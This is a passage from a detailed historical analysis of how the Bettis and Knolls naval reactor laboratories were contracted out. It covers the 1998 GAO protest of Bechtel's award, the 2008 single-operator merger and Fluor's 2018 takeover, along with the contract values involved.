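| Overall technical score | 357.25 | 282.75 |
| Price: fixed fee for up to ten years | $79 million | $58.4 million |

The award panel changed two of these grades, and both changes helped Bechtel. Under the technical panel's original grades, Bechtel would still have led overall, but the two companies would have tied on independent technical judgment. The award panel later relied heavily on that criterion to justify Bechtel's higher price, so Westinghouse had good reason to attack the change.

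Westinghouse challenged nearly every part of the evaluation, but GAO reviews whether the agency's judgment was reasonable and followed the published criteria, rather than grading the bids again. A losing bidder's disagreement is not enough to overturn that judgment. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the government ran a defensible competition, but weaker evidence that Bechtel was the better company.

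### Independence and the pending sale

The technical panel praised Westinghouse's understanding of why Bettis had to be independent. But Westinghouse had not explained whether Bettis would have its own board of directors or how such a board would deal with the laboratory's general manager, which the panel called a major weakness. The panel also saw a moderate risk in the sale of the company. Westinghouse had promised that the Bettis contracts would be honored after the sale, but it had not shown how it could guarantee that an unknown new parent would leave the general manager alone.

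Westinghouse argued that the request for bids had never mentioned a pending sale, so the panel had judged its bid on a secret criterion. GAO rejected this because the request had asked how each company would protect the laboratory's independence, which a change of owner affected. The argument could not have helped Westinghouse much anyway, because the government's rules for the competition barred a bid with a major weakness from receiving the top grade, and Westinghouse had not contested that rule. Westinghouse also argued that Bechtel hadn't named its Bettis directors either. GAO replied that the panel cared about the board's relationship with the general manager, which Bechtel had described.

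GAO agreed with the evaluators that the government's promised right to approve a sale of the operator's stock also did not fully deal with a change higher up the chain of ownership.

Later events support the panel's caution. In September 1998, CBS expected Morrison Knudsen to own 60% of the government business and BNFL 40%, with BNFL choosing two of its five directors, but it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the structure was still under discussion with the Energy and Defense Departments. Goodwin (1998) reported that Strom Thurmond, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was worried about defense technology passing to foreign companies. The business for sale included what *Westinghouse goes to BNFL/Morrison Knudsen*, in Nuclear Engineering International, called "naval nuclear technology".

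By March 1999 the buyers had changed their plan. Under MK and BNFL USA Group's *Amended and Restated Consortium Agreement* (1999), Morrison Knudsen would solely own a new company for classified defense work. BNFL would share in that company's profits and losses and nominate one of its seven directors. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the owners split Westinghouse into three companies, partly to ease American concern about British involvement in defense work.

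GAO did not list British ownership among the evaluators' reasons, so its account does not show that ownership decided the award. But if Westinghouse had won, the government would have signed contracts lasting up to ten years in August 1998 without knowing who would control the operator. The buyers took another seven months to reach their final arrangement.

Bechtel's plan relied on a written corporate policy that gave Bettis autonomy and barred other Bechtel companies from recruiting its staff. Rickover had complained of similar poaching at Knolls in the 1950s. The technical panel liked the policy but thought Bechtel had not explained how far the policy restricted the general manager's authority over money and corporate risk. The panel counted this as a major weakness, which kept Bechtel's grade no higher than excellent.

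The award panel found a fuller version of the policy in the executive summary of Bechtel's bid, which the technical panel had not been allowed to consider. It decided that the limits were acceptable, found another major strength and raised the grade to outstanding. It also asked Bechtel for the complete document. Westinghouse complained that this let Bechtel exceed the 50-page limit on its technical proposal. GAO found that the award panel was free to read the whole bid and that the summary alone justified the higher grade.

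Officials obtained a further document from Bechtel but did not ask Westinghouse about the sale, even though the buyers' names had been public for seven weeks before the award. Westinghouse argued that the government should have held discussions, but it never answered the agencies' reasons for not doing so, and GAO treated the point as abandoned. Talking to Westinghouse might have removed some of the doubt about the sale, but probably not all of it, because the ownership remained unsettled for so long.

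### The dispute over managers' bonuses

Bechtel paid bonuses out of the profits of all its companies and proposed to include Bettis managers. Westinghouse argued that this would undermine the independence the government wanted. A manager whose bonus grew with Bechtel's profits might favor other Bechtel companies when buying goods or services for the laboratory. A bad year elsewhere in the corporation might also cut bonuses at Bettis and drive good people away.

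The evaluators had listed the bonus plan as a major strength, but their records contained no evidence that they had considered whether it threatened the laboratory's independence. GAO therefore held a hearing on November 6 and questioned the chairmen of both panels, who said they cared less about where the money came from than about what a manager had to do to earn it. Bechtel would rank Bettis managers on the customer's satisfaction and their technical work. A sample form in the bid referred to profitability, but GAO accepted that Bechtel would replace that measure when it adapted the form for Bettis.

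GAO also thought the fixed fee left the managers little opportunity to enrich their parent company. The government had to approve the laboratory's purchasing system, cost-reimbursement subcontracts of $25,000 or more, and fixed-price subcontracts of $100,000 or more. Bettis had to treat other Bechtel companies like any outside supplier and generally had to hold a competition before buying from them. If corporate profits collapsed, the Bettis fee could cover the bonuses, or the government could agree to pay them as a contract cost.

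Westinghouse also complained that Bechtel's bonuses would be too small. The existing Bettis plan allowed a manager to receive a bonus of up to 33 percent of annual pay, but it capped total bonuses at 0.44 percent of the laboratory's payroll. For the 2,900 employees that Bechtel counted in 1999, the cap equaled about 13 average salaries, enough to give the full 33 percent to fewer than 40 people on average pay. Westinghouse did not reveal what it had actually paid, and GAO saw no basis for its claim that managers would be far worse off.

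The two complaints also conflicted, because a small bonus is not much of a temptation. A Bettis manager's decisions had very little effect on that manager's share of the profits of a company with $12.6 billion in annual revenue. Westinghouse was right, though, that the evaluators should have considered the risk before the award and recorded their reasons, instead of explaining them at a hearing three months later.

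### The pension deficit

The Bettis pension plan was part of Westinghouse's corporate plan, although the company had accounted for it separately since 1988. By Westinghouse's figures, the Bettis plan was 54.9 percent funded at the start of 1997, compared with 77.5 percent for the whole corporate plan. The award panel put the projected Bettis deficit at $65.8 million and noted that the Energy Department would be responsible for it.

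Bidders had to show that they could manage a pension fund for at least 2,700 people. The technical panel gave Westinghouse credit for its experience with large plans but called the pension deficit a major weakness. Westinghouse had promised full funding without explaining how the shortfall had arisen or how it would do better. As a result, it received only a "good" for corporate resources.

Westinghouse replied that the request for bids had not asked how well funded a company's plans were, and that a shortfall does not prove bad management. It also argued that the deficit would be the same whichever company won, because the winner would take over the Bettis plan's assets and debts and the government would cover the debts. GAO answered that Westinghouse's record with this plan was clearly relevant to whether it could manage the next one. GAO called the company's explanations for the growing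 shortfall mitigating but did not describe them, so it is hard to tell how much of the deficit was Westinghouse's fault.

Bechtel had not disclosed how well funded its own three pension plans were. The panel called this a minor weakness, having found that one of the plans was overfunded. Nobody established whether the other two were adequately funded. The government knew more about Westinghouse's pensions than about Bechtel's, and Westinghouse could fairly complain about that, but it did not claim that Bechtel's plans were underfunded.

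The deficit was more than three times the difference between the two companies' fees. A fixed fee controls only one of the ways a parent company can cost the government money. Naval Reactors directed the technical work at Bettis in detail, but Westinghouse managed the pension fund at corporate headquarters, and the government had to pay for the deficit. The 1998 terms required the winner to set up a pension plan for Bettis separate from its other plans, which made a later handover simpler.

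### Fifty years of experience

The evaluators rated both Westinghouse and Bechtel "excellent" for past performance, which Westinghouse thought absurd. It had run Bettis for half a century and managed other large nuclear sites. Bechtel cited only one management and operating contract, at the Nevada Test Site, and much of its other work was managing cleanup projects. The evaluators acknowledged that Bechtel had limited experience of research on the scale of Bettis but counted this as a minor weakness.

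They considered a company's ability to manage large, complicated contracts more important than direct experience of the work, because the new operator would inherit a functioning laboratory. This follows from the terms of the handover, because when all the staff move to the new company, most of the knowledge needed to design a reactor moves with them, and the departing parent cannot claim it as an advantage. A contractor replacing Westinghouse in 1950 would have had to supply the engineers, but in 1998 they were already there, and the government mainly needed a competent employer for them.

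One customer had also given negative information about Bechtel, which the panel considered but left out of its written evaluation. GAO accepted the explanation that the same customer had rated Bechtel excellent in three of five categories and that the other references were favorable.

The environmental and safety grades hurt Westinghouse more. It had received 43 notices of violation or noncompliance in five years. Westinghouse argued that this was a small number for a company that ran so many hazardous sites and had obtained more than 750 environmental permits, and that a company with less experience running such sites would naturally have a cleaner record. The argument has some merit, but Westinghouse gave GAO no analysis to show that 43 was low for the work it had done. GAO also found that the evaluators had taken Westinghouse's greater risk into account and that violations could occur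 at Bechtel's sites too.

A Westinghouse employee was injured in an industrial accident on June 7, 1993, and died a week later. The accident also caused $333,700 in damage. Westinghouse reported no deaths in the last five years, using a period that began on June 9, 1993. On a neighboring page, it used calendar years beginning in January 1993 for its more favorable figures on working days lost to injury. The technical panel treated this as selective reporting but still graded Westinghouse excellent on safety. The award panel lowered the grade to good because of the omission and the severity of the accident.

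Westinghouse replied that it had followed its normal record-keeping and that the accident happened two days before the five-year period began. But the death fell within the period, and GAO found that the evaluators could reasonably doubt the company's candor. Leaving the accident out probably hurt Westinghouse more than reporting it would have, especially with a customer that relied on its contractors for frank advice about reactors.

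### Was Bechtel worth another $20 million?

Bechtel asked for a fee $20.6 million, or 35 percent, higher than Westinghouse's over the full ten years, a difference of about $2 million a year. The award panel compared this difference with the cost of the work rather than with Westinghouse's fee. The government expected to spend up to $6.25 billion under the two contracts, so the extra fee came to about 0.3 percent of that spending.

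Westinghouse protested that this calculation made the difference look trivial and that the government had in effect ignored price. GAO disagreed, because the panel had listed every bidder's total fee and knew the exact extra cost, and all the bidders had known that price would count least.

Judging the higher fee as a percentage of total spending makes sense as long as the fee buys something that affects the rest of the spending. If slightly better technical advice from Bettis under Bechtel reduced total costs by a third of one percent, the government would recover the whole difference. The panel argued that biased advice could lead to expensive repairs in shipyards or on ships around the world, and that a single death or serious accident could easily cost more than the extra fee. Bechtel was the only one of the six bidders graded outstanding for independent technical judgment, and the only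 one graded at least excellent on every criterion. It also proposed to pay its managers' bonuses itself, while the existing plan allowed Westinghouse to charge them to the government.

The panel could not show that the difference between an "excellent" and an "outstanding" management plan would produce savings of this kind. The same engineers would give the advice in either case, and Naval Reactors would check it. The better argument for Bechtel was that its ownership was stable while Westinghouse's was about to change. Paying $2 million a year to avoid that uncertainty seems reasonable at a laboratory responsible for the reactors of much of the fleet.

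### Bechtel takes over

Westinghouse was still running Bettis when GAO denied its protests in December 1998, four months after the award on August 13. Bechtel took over early in 1999. In a press release of April 29, it said it had taken on the contracts "earlier this year", and a Department of Energy list of contractors in Idaho shows Bechtel Bettis at the Naval Reactors Facility from 1999. The laboratory's August 1999 environmental report, which Bechtel Bettis prepared, has a new Energy Department contract number, whereas KAPL, Inc. had kept General Electric's contract number.

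In April, Bechtel announced that it was buying two CBS divisions, in Schenectady and Pittsburgh, that procured equipment for the naval nuclear program. Within months of the handover, Bettis therefore had a parent with other business in the same program, as it had under CBS. The rules on dealing with sister companies, which GAO had cited when it dismissed the complaint about bonuses, now applied in practice.

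## Why were the two laboratories put under one operator in 2008, and did they stay independent of each other?

By early 2008 Bechtel had run Bettis for nine years, and Lockheed Martin had owned the operator of Knolls for thirteen. The government then invited companies to bid for both laboratories together, and Bechtel won. The official reason for combining them was efficiency. NNSA also promised that the laboratories would keep "complete technical independence", although the new contract was intended to merge much of their administration.

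### One competition for two laboratories

The Energy Department and the Navy announced on February 26, 2008, that one company would run both laboratories, as the reporter George Lobsenz wrote the following week. The formal request for bids is dated March 12, so some accounts date the start of the competition to February and others to March. Companies had until May 29 to reply. The government received three bids, half as many as for Bettis alone in 1998, and chose Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation on September 18.

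Each department still signed its own contract with the winner. Before 2008, each had held separate contracts for Bettis and Knolls, so the competition reduced four contracts to two. Defense Daily reported that bidders had to create a subsidiary "to run each lab", which sounds like two companies. The government accepted a single subsidiary for both, so either the wording was loose or the government changed its mind.

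Bechtel planned to keep the general managers of both laboratories, Morgan Smith at Bettis and Mike Quinn at Knolls. NNSA announced that the new company would start work on February 1, 2009. A later contract amendment ended the handover period on January 31 at the Bettis sites and on February 1 at the Knolls sites, so Bechtel may have taken over Knolls a day after Bettis.

### Six billion dollars or 9.7 billion?

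Bechtel valued the two five-year contracts at $6 billion combined. The Pentagon's notice, which Defense Mirror's *Bechtel awarded a contract for Naval Nuclear Propulsion work* (2008) reproduces, put the value at $9,723,700,000. Daniel Garrun, writing for a naval trade publication, printed both figures without reconciling them.

The Pentagon's figure differs from Bechtel's mainly because it includes options to extend the work. The Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2009) put the first five years of the department's contract at $3.25 billion. That leaves about $2.75 billion of Bechtel's $6 billion for the Navy's contract.

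It is harder to tell whether the $9.7 billion covers one contract or both. The notice gives the Navy's contract number, and the figure widely reported in 2018 was also for the Navy's contract alone. But if the $9.7 billion covers only that contract, its options would be worth about $7 billion, two and a half times the value of its first five years. If it covers both contracts, the options would add only $3.7 billion to a first period worth $6 billion. Neither reading fits well, though the first follows the wording of the notice. Adding the two figures together would be wrong, because both include the Navy's first five years.

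The Department of Energy estimated that its side of the work cost $4.3 billion over the first five fiscal years, about a third more than the earlier estimate of $3.25 billion. Bechtel's fees for those years totaled $34.2 million, or 0.8 percent of the $4.3 billion. The company had agreed to accept 82.5 percent of the maximum fee.

Between fiscal years 2010 and 2012, the estimated annual cost rose from $761 million to $1.04 billion, but Bechtel's annual fee rose by only about $4,400. The department calculates the fee from an agreed base, which need not grow as fast as total spending. In those years at least, the company therefore had almost no financial reason to want a bigger program.

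### Why Naval Reactors wanted one operator

The Department of Energy's *Program Details* (2008), a briefing book for the incoming administration, presents the single contract as one of several efforts to find efficiencies "in light of growing requirements and constrained budgets". The book's budget figures make this plausible. Naval Reactors had $775 million in the department's budget for fiscal year 2008, and the department's baseline plan kept it at a little over $800 million a year through 2013, in 2008 dollars. Naval Reactors thought it would need $1.04 billion in 2010 and $1.35 billion in 2013, including inflation.

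Naval Reactors needed the extra money to start on a reactor for the submarines that would replace the Ohio class, and on another for a nuclear-powered cruiser. It also had to prepare to refuel a training prototype in New York and replace the spent fuel facility in Idaho, which was more than fifty years old. A review that began in fiscal year 2006 had already led the program to take more than $270 million out of planned technology and design work, because it had been neglecting cleanup, spent fuel and old buildings. Congress then cut another $47 million over two years.

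Merging payroll offices could not have closed a gap of that size. Bechtel itself predicted savings of only "millions of dollars each year". Still, the government made those savings a factor in deciding whether to extend the contract after 2013, along with technical performance and cost. It did extend the contract, so it was presumably satisfied, but the extension does not show how much the government saved.

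Defense Daily gave a broader explanation, describing the award as part of an Energy Department effort to reduce the number of contractors in its nuclear weapons and fuel complex, in the hope that the sites would cooperate more closely. The article named no official as its source for this, and the briefing book treats the merger as Naval Reactors' own decision. Naval Reactors had long kept apart from departmental policies, and budget pressure gave it reason enough to act, though the department may well have encouraged the merger.

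The government probably acted in 2008 because Bechtel's contracts for Bettis, awarded in 1998 for up to ten years, were about to run out and it had to choose an operator for Bettis anyway. The laboratories were already looking for joint savings while different companies ran them, and Bechtel argued in its bid that removing the "corporate barriers" would speed this up.

### The government merges its own offices

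Naval Reactors merged its field offices at about the time it announced the competition. It had kept separate representatives in Pittsburgh and Schenectady since Rickover's early years. The Department of Energy's *FY 2008 Congressional Budget* (2007) has a separate line for the Pittsburgh office, and its *FY 2009 Congressional Budget* (2008) still has one for Schenectady in a table dated January 30, 2008. On February 26, a single Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office announced the competition.

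The merger had therefore taken place by late February 2008, consistent with the briefing book's date of "early 2008". January 30 is a less reliable earliest date because budget tables can lag behind a reorganization. One later contract amendment still names the "Pittsburgh Naval Reactors Office" as the issuer, but this was probably an old form, because the March request for bids already used the new name. The merged office still exists. In April 2026 it issued the Department of Energy's *Central Alarm System (CAS) Relocation Project* (2026), an environmental form for moving an alarm station at Bettis.

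After the merger, one field office administered the contract for both laboratories, including budgets, approvals and assessments of the company. Engineers at headquarters in Washington continued to make the major technical decisions. Headquarters could still compare the laboratories' work, but neither laboratory had its own field office to argue for it anymore.

### Independent of whom?

NNSA did not explain whether "complete technical independence" meant independence from the parent company or from the other laboratory. Bechtel's bid covered both, with much more on independence from the parent company. The Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* made Bechtel's management and handover plans part of the contract.

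Bechtel extended to Knolls the written policy it already used to protect Bettis from the rest of the company, which included limits on recruiting staff. Nobody elsewhere in Bechtel could review the laboratories' technical work or budgets unless a general manager asked in writing. If a general manager judged that a new Bechtel business opportunity would compromise the laboratories' independence, the company had to give it up.

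To protect their independence from each other, Bettis and Knolls would remain separate organizations, and each general manager would report individually to Tom Hash, the chairman of the operator's board. Neither manager sat on the board, which expected to meet only once a year. So on paper, the head of Knolls could disagree with the head of Bettis without first settling the matter inside the company.

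In the same plan, Bechtel also proposed to base part of the two managers' bonuses on how well their laboratories worked together to find savings, provided that neither lost its independent technical judgment. It would also reward progress on joint systems for preparing budgets, setting priorities and correcting problems. Of these, the system for setting priorities came closest to engineering, because deciding which problem to study first is partly a technical judgment. But Naval Reactors had to approve the bonuses and could have objected if a manager had lost money for disagreeing with the other laboratory.

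### What the laboratories were to share

Bechtel wanted one group to provide finance, human resources, computing, purchasing, security and building management for all the sites. It pointed to the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, where it was combining business services while trying to keep the science separate. That arrangement was only a year or two old, so there was not much evidence that it worked.

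The government required common pay and benefits at the two laboratories, and the operator had to submit a plan for them within twelve months of taking over. Until the government approved the plan, existing employees kept their own laboratory's terms, and new employees at both laboratories received a benefit package based on the one at Knolls. Bechtel expected common terms to make it easier to lend or transfer people between sites. It also planned to combine college recruiting where it could.

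Exchanges of staff could affect technical independence more than a common employer would. An engineer from Knolls may notice a weak assumption that everyone at Bettis has stopped questioning, but after twenty years of exchanges the two staffs might make the same assumptions. In 2008 they had mixed very little at the top, with 28 of the 29 people on the Bettis leadership team coming from Bettis and one from Knolls. Any convergence was also likely to be slow, because no more than 3 percent of Bettis employees had left voluntarily in any of the previous five years.

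### Separate ships and a single name

The laboratories still lead the design of different ships, Bettis for the newest carriers and Knolls for the newest submarines, according to the Department of Energy. The Columbia class, which replaces the Ohio class, is the most useful example. The 2008 briefing book expected its reactor design to begin by 2010, so most of that work took place under a single operator, and Knolls still had the lead.

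This is good evidence that Bettis and Knolls remained separate engineering organizations, but weaker evidence that they gave Naval Reactors competing advice. If Bettis designs the carrier plant and Knolls the submarine plant, the two may seldom study the same question. Planning had also become more unified. By October 2011 the contract had a single list of technical functions for both laboratories, from reactor physics to valve engineering, and required the operator to prepare a seven-year work plan covering them.

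Bettis and Knolls got a joint name, the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, in 2016, seven years after Bechtel took over Knolls. The Naval Sea Systems Command was using the name for Bechtel's contracts by July 2018. Despite the singular name, the Department of Energy's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' DOE Facilities* (2026) still describes the Naval Nuclear Laboratory as two laboratories, and the department's *Powering the Navy* also treats Bettis and Knolls as separate facilities, with a combined staff of nearly 8,000.

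So the name is poor evidence of a technical merger, but it gave the staff a common identity that belonged to the government program rather than to Bechtel. Naval Reactors could keep the name when the operating company changed.

### What Naval Reactors gave up

When different companies ran the two laboratories, Naval Reactors had the competition that Rickover had wanted, and it could get a second opinion from people whose employer had no stake in the first. Before 2009, a mistake that Knolls found in a Bettis design would have embarrassed Bechtel but not Lockheed Martin, which ran Knolls. Afterward, the same company was responsible for both laboratories and might have preferred to settle the matter quietly.

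Having a second company running a laboratory also gave Naval Reactors a possible replacement for the first. When Bechtel bid for Knolls, it could cite its decade at Bettis, and its managers already knew Naval Reactors. Once Bechtel ran both laboratories, there was no other current operator to turn to. Bechtel also owned Bechtel Plant Machinery, the main contractor for buying reactor equipment, so Naval Reactors depended on one parent company for both laboratories and much of its purchasing.

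The single contract also weakened a more ordinary form of pressure on the operator, the threat of losing work. Before 2009, the government could in principle have replaced the operator of one laboratory and left the other alone. The new contract had a single option to extend, which covered both. The government could still move a project from Knolls to Bettis, as Rickover's staff had considered doing in 1955, but Bechtel would have kept the work. The move might have hurt Knolls's budget and its staff's pride, but it would hardly have affected the company.

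### The case that little changed

The counterargument is that the rivalry was between the laboratories' engineers, who stayed. By 1998 Naval Reactors required the parent company to stay out of the laboratory's technical work. If Bechtel and Lockheed Martin both complied, neither was giving technical advice. That advice came from Bettis and Knolls, and Naval Reactors could still get it from both after one parent company left.

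The companies also had little financial reason to compete. Bechtel's fee barely changed while the estimated cost of the work grew by more than a third, so taking a project from the other laboratory would have earned Bechtel little profit. The laboratories were probably motivated more by professional pride and the wish to design the next ship, and neither motive required separate parent companies.

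A company from outside the program could take over a laboratory. Bechtel had never run a naval reactor laboratory when it won Bettis in 1998. Combining the laboratories could also make it easier for a later winner to take over both. Knolls still relied on Lockheed Martin's corporate systems for some services, and Bechtel promised to leave both laboratories with systems that could operate without any parent company. However, the shared services would make it harder to give Bettis to one company and Knolls to another.

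The number of bids may have fallen from six to three because the larger contract discouraged competitors, because Bechtel was in a strong position as the operator of Bettis, or because mergers had left fewer companies able to bid. Two competitions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The reply is convincing about replacement, because the government had already shown that it could bring in an outsider. It is less convincing about advice, because a parent company that stays out of technical arguments can still influence how willing people are to argue, through its power to appoint the general managers and propose their bonuses. From 2009 one board held that power over both laboratories, and it had promised the government savings that depended on the two cooperating.

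### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a list of the technical questions that Naval Reactors put to both laboratories before and after 2009. It would show how often the laboratories worked separately, how often they disagreed, and whether their disagreements changed any decisions. Fewer such questions after 2009 would mean that Naval Reactors was asking for fewer second opinions. If the number held steady but the answers agreed more often, the cause might be shared thinking or more mature technology.

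Records of design errors would also help, especially if they showed whether the other laboratory found the mistake and how long the operator took to report it. The career histories of senior engineers would be useful too, and could be compared with the single Knolls employee on the Bettis leadership team in 2008. It would also help to know whether the laboratories still check each other's calculations with separate computer programs, since two teams using the same program can repeat the same error.

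Much of this material is probably classified or internal to Naval Reactors. The public evidence supports a narrower claim than NNSA's. It indicates that the laboratories kept separate design responsibilities and, under the 2009 arrangement, separate general managers, but that the government deliberately reduced their administrative independence. People outside the program do not know whether Naval Reactors still gets two independent answers to a difficult question.

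## How did Fluor replace Bechtel in 2018, and where does the contract stand now?

Bechtel's contracts for the two laboratories expired on September 30, 2018, and Fluor took over the next day. They were the only bidders. Fluor's contracts run to September 30, 2028, and the Navy has added a good deal of money to its half of them. Bechtel remains in the program because it still owns the main company that buys reactor equipment for the ships.

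### The competition

In November 2013 the government extended Bechtel's contracts for another five years, and it invited bids as they neared expiry rather than dismissing the company partway through. Defense Industry Daily's *The US Navy's Nuclear Propulsion Contracts* puts the Navy's share of that extension at $7.07 billion and the two departments' combined share at about $13 billion. The Navy figure suggests that the $9.7 billion in the Pentagon's 2008 notice covered the Navy's contract alone.

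The new competition was public by November 20, 2017, the date of an amended notice in SAM Daily's *Management and Operation of the Naval Nuclear Laboratory* (2017). The Department of Energy's contract with Fluor gives the later dates. The two departments issued a joint request for bids on January 2, 2018, and received Fluor's proposal on March 5, the last day for bids. The Energy Department signed the contract on July 12, and Fluor took over on October 1.

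The 2018 competition and handover were quick. Bidders had about nine weeks to write their proposals, compared with eleven in 2008. Fluor then had less than twelve weeks to prepare for the takeover, compared with more than nineteen for Bechtel before it took over Knolls. One prospective bidder doubted that a new parent company could check the laboratories' purchasing and accounting systems in the time available. The Department of Energy replied in *Additional Vendor Questions and Government Answers/Responses* (2018) that there was enough time.

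The schedule was realistic because little had to change. A Pentagon notice reproduced in HigherGov's *N0002418C2130*, a database entry on the Navy's contract, says the government required the winner to take on the entire workforce at its current pay. The Energy Department estimated that the transition would cost $250,000 under its contract, a small sum for work worth billions.

Outsiders had to bid without some of the information that Bechtel had. Officials considered a meeting for bidders or a virtual tour of the sites, but decided that the documents on their website were enough, according to the Department of Energy's *Vendor Questions and Government Answers/Responses* (2018). One bidder understood that Bechtel had placed more than $550 million in subcontracts in fiscal year 2017, with less than a tenth going to small businesses, although the goal for the new contract was 34 percent. The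 bidder asked how much subcontracting the government planned for 2019 and how much of it would go to large companies with little or no competition. The Department of Energy's *Third Round of Vendor Questions and Government Answers/Responses* (2018) shows that officials declined to provide these figures, though Bechtel presumably had a good idea of them.

The winner had to perform the work through a newly organized company, which might have hurt Bechtel because its existing company was nine years old. Officials said that a company created earlier only to run the laboratories would also qualify.

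### Why did Bechtel lose?

Naval Reactors has given only one public reason for choosing Fluor. NAVSEA's *Naval Reactors awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion, LLC* (2018) calls Fluor's contracts "the best value to the government". Agencies routinely use this phrase when they have weighed price against quality, and it doesn't show which of the two decided the award.

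Price may have helped Fluor win. Fluor agreed to accept 50 percent of the maximum fee under the Energy Department's contract, whereas Bechtel's 2008 contract gave Bechtel 82.5 percent. But Bechtel's 2018 offer is not public, and Bechtel may have cut its fee just as far. The government gave price the least weight in 1998, so a cheaper bid would not necessarily have won in 2018.

Bechtel certainly bid for the contract. The day after the award, a spokesperson told Dan Leone that the company would "assess our path forward" after its debriefing, the meeting at which officials explain a decision to a losing bidder. Leone's *Fluor Taking Over Naval Nuclear Laboratory Oct. 1, Under Big New Contracts* (2018) also reported that the Navy had received two offers but would not name the other bidder. ExchangeMonitor's *Navy Triggers Options on Fluor’s Nuclear Propulsion Contract* (2021) later reported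 that Fluor and Bechtel had been the only two bidders.

There is no sign that Bechtel protested the award to Fluor. Fluor took over on schedule, less than three months after the award, and a fully argued protest would probably have delayed the handover. Westinghouse's protests in 1998 were still pending nearly four months after the award they challenged. Bechtel could, however, have filed a protest and quickly withdrawn it.

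Outsiders know much less about this decision than about the one in 1998 because nobody protested it. Westinghouse challenged the 1998 award, so GAO had to explain its ruling, which made public the grades, the panel's objections and the argument over bonuses. Fluor may have had a much better management plan than Bechtel, or it may have won narrowly on price.

### Bechtel Plant Machinery

Bechtel's equipment-buying company, Bechtel Plant Machinery, works from Monroeville, near Pittsburgh, and Schenectady. It almost certainly grew out of the two CBS divisions that Bechtel agreed to buy in April 1999, since those divisions did the same work in the same two areas.

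The 2018 competition did not include Bechtel Plant Machinery (BPMI). When a bidder asked about the benefits of employees who transferred from BPMI to the laboratories, officials answered with a rule for "BPMI (or successor contractor)". Employees who moved between BPMI and the laboratories after the handover would keep their length of service for benefits other than pensions. Officials evidently regarded BPMI as a separate contractor that they might one day replace too, and expected such transfers to continue.

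The Navy continued to give Bechtel work throughout. In May 2018, while officials were still considering the laboratory bids, Bechtel received contract modifications worth more than $250 million. Defense Industry Daily reported that it won three contracts totaling $1.7 billion that December, two months after it had left Bettis and Knolls.

It is still there. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* describes a $927.6 million modification, paid for with fiscal 2026 shipbuilding money, for work expected to continue until September 2035, seven years after Fluor's contracts end. The Navy did not hold a competition because it said there was "only one responsible source".

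The 2018 handover removed Bechtel from the design work but left it in charge of much of the purchasing. If Naval Reactors had lost confidence in Bechtel as a corporation, it would also have needed to replace the equipment company, and the Navy's stated reason for not holding a competition suggests that it did not think a replacement was available.

The split does have an advantage. From 2009 to 2018, a Bettis engineer who found fault with a pump that Bechtel Plant Machinery had bought was criticizing a sister company. Since then, the laboratory's operator and Bechtel Plant Machinery have had different parent companies, and Fluor has no reason to protect Bechtel's reputation. Naval Reactors may have welcomed this, but did not mention it when announcing the award.

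Keeping the equipment contracts also gave Bechtel a good reason to hand over the laboratories without protesting, since it would need Naval Reactors as a customer for many years. Westinghouse had much less to lose when it protested in 1998, because it was leaving engineering.

### What the contracts are worth now

The $30 billion figure that most reports gave in 2018 is the sum of two contracts with different structures. The Energy Department's contract came to just over $17 billion: $8.5 billion for the first five years, another $8.5 billion for a single five-year option, and $250,000 for the transition. The Navy's contract began at $1.22 billion, and a series of yearly options brought it to $13.07 billion.

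The Department of Energy exercised its option, which extended its contract from October 2023 to September 2028. The Navy decides each year whether to continue its own contract, and has until November 30, sixty days after the government's fiscal year ends, to commit to the next year. In principle, the Navy can therefore stop much sooner than the Energy Department, but one operator performs both contracts with one staff, and it is hard to see how the Navy could end its contract without disrupting the other.

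The Navy's yearly options have grown each time, from $1.07 billion for fiscal 2020 to $1.40 billion for 2025 and $2.05 billion for 2026. Outside this yearly cycle, the Navy also added $1.78 billion in March 2020 and $560 million in May 2025. By November 2025 the potential value of the Navy's contract had reached $19.2 billion, 47 percent more than at the start, according to HigherGov. Adding the original estimate for the Energy Department's contract brings the total for the two contracts to about $36 billion, so the familiar $30 billion figure is out of date.

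Fluor received two more contract modifications in 2026. The first, for $1,034,700,000, appears in the Pentagon's list of awards for that day, *Contracts for June 2, 2026* (Department of War, 2026). The Navy committed about $233 million of it immediately. The second, for $2.41 billion, came on October 23. According to Obando (2026), in *Fluor subsidiary nabs $2.4B Navy nuclear contract*, 47 percent of the work will go to Bettis and the Pittsburgh area, 45 percent to Schenectady and 8 percent to Idaho.

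The October award is probably the yearly option for fiscal 2027, since it falls within the sixty days and is only somewhat larger than the one before. The $19.2 billion already includes the options that the Navy had yet to use, so the October award probably should not be added to it. The June award is more likely to be new work, because it came in the middle of a fiscal year, like the additions of 2020 and 2025.

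### Six bidders, then three, then two

| Competition | Laboratories | Bidders | Operator's parent before | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Bettis | 6 | Westinghouse (CBS) | Bechtel |
| 2008 | Bettis and Knolls | 3 | Bechtel at Bettis, Lockheed Martin at Knolls | Bechtel |
| 2018 | Bettis and Knolls | 2 | Bechtel | Fluor |

The 2018 figure is reliable because it comes from the Pentagon's award notice, which HigherGov reproduces. That notice is for the Navy's contract, but bidders had to submit a single offer for both contracts.

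Merging the laboratories may explain part of the fall from six to three, but not the fall from three to two, because the government also offered both laboratories together in 2008. The demands on bidders probably contributed. In 2018 officials preferred companies that could cite five Energy Department or Navy contracts worth at least $100 million each, and few can. The parent company also had to guarantee the work of a subsidiary it was not supposed to interfere with, in return for a very small fee. A low fee saves the government money but gives a busy engineering company less reason to bid.

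The government needs only one good rival to replace an operator. Bechtel had been at Bettis for nearly twenty years when it lost to Fluor, the only other bidder, in 2018. That loss is better evidence that an operator faces a real threat of replacement than a competition with many bidders that the existing operator wins. Two bidders can also compete hard on price if each knows that the other is serious.

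With only two companies bidding, a change in one company's plans could have ended the competition. In 2019, about a year after taking over the laboratories, Fluor announced that it would sell its government business and leave federal contracting, ExchangeMonitor reported. Had Fluor decided this two years earlier, Bechtel might have been the only bidder. Naval Reactors could then have negotiated, delayed, or sought another bidder, but it could not have credibly threatened to give the work to someone else.

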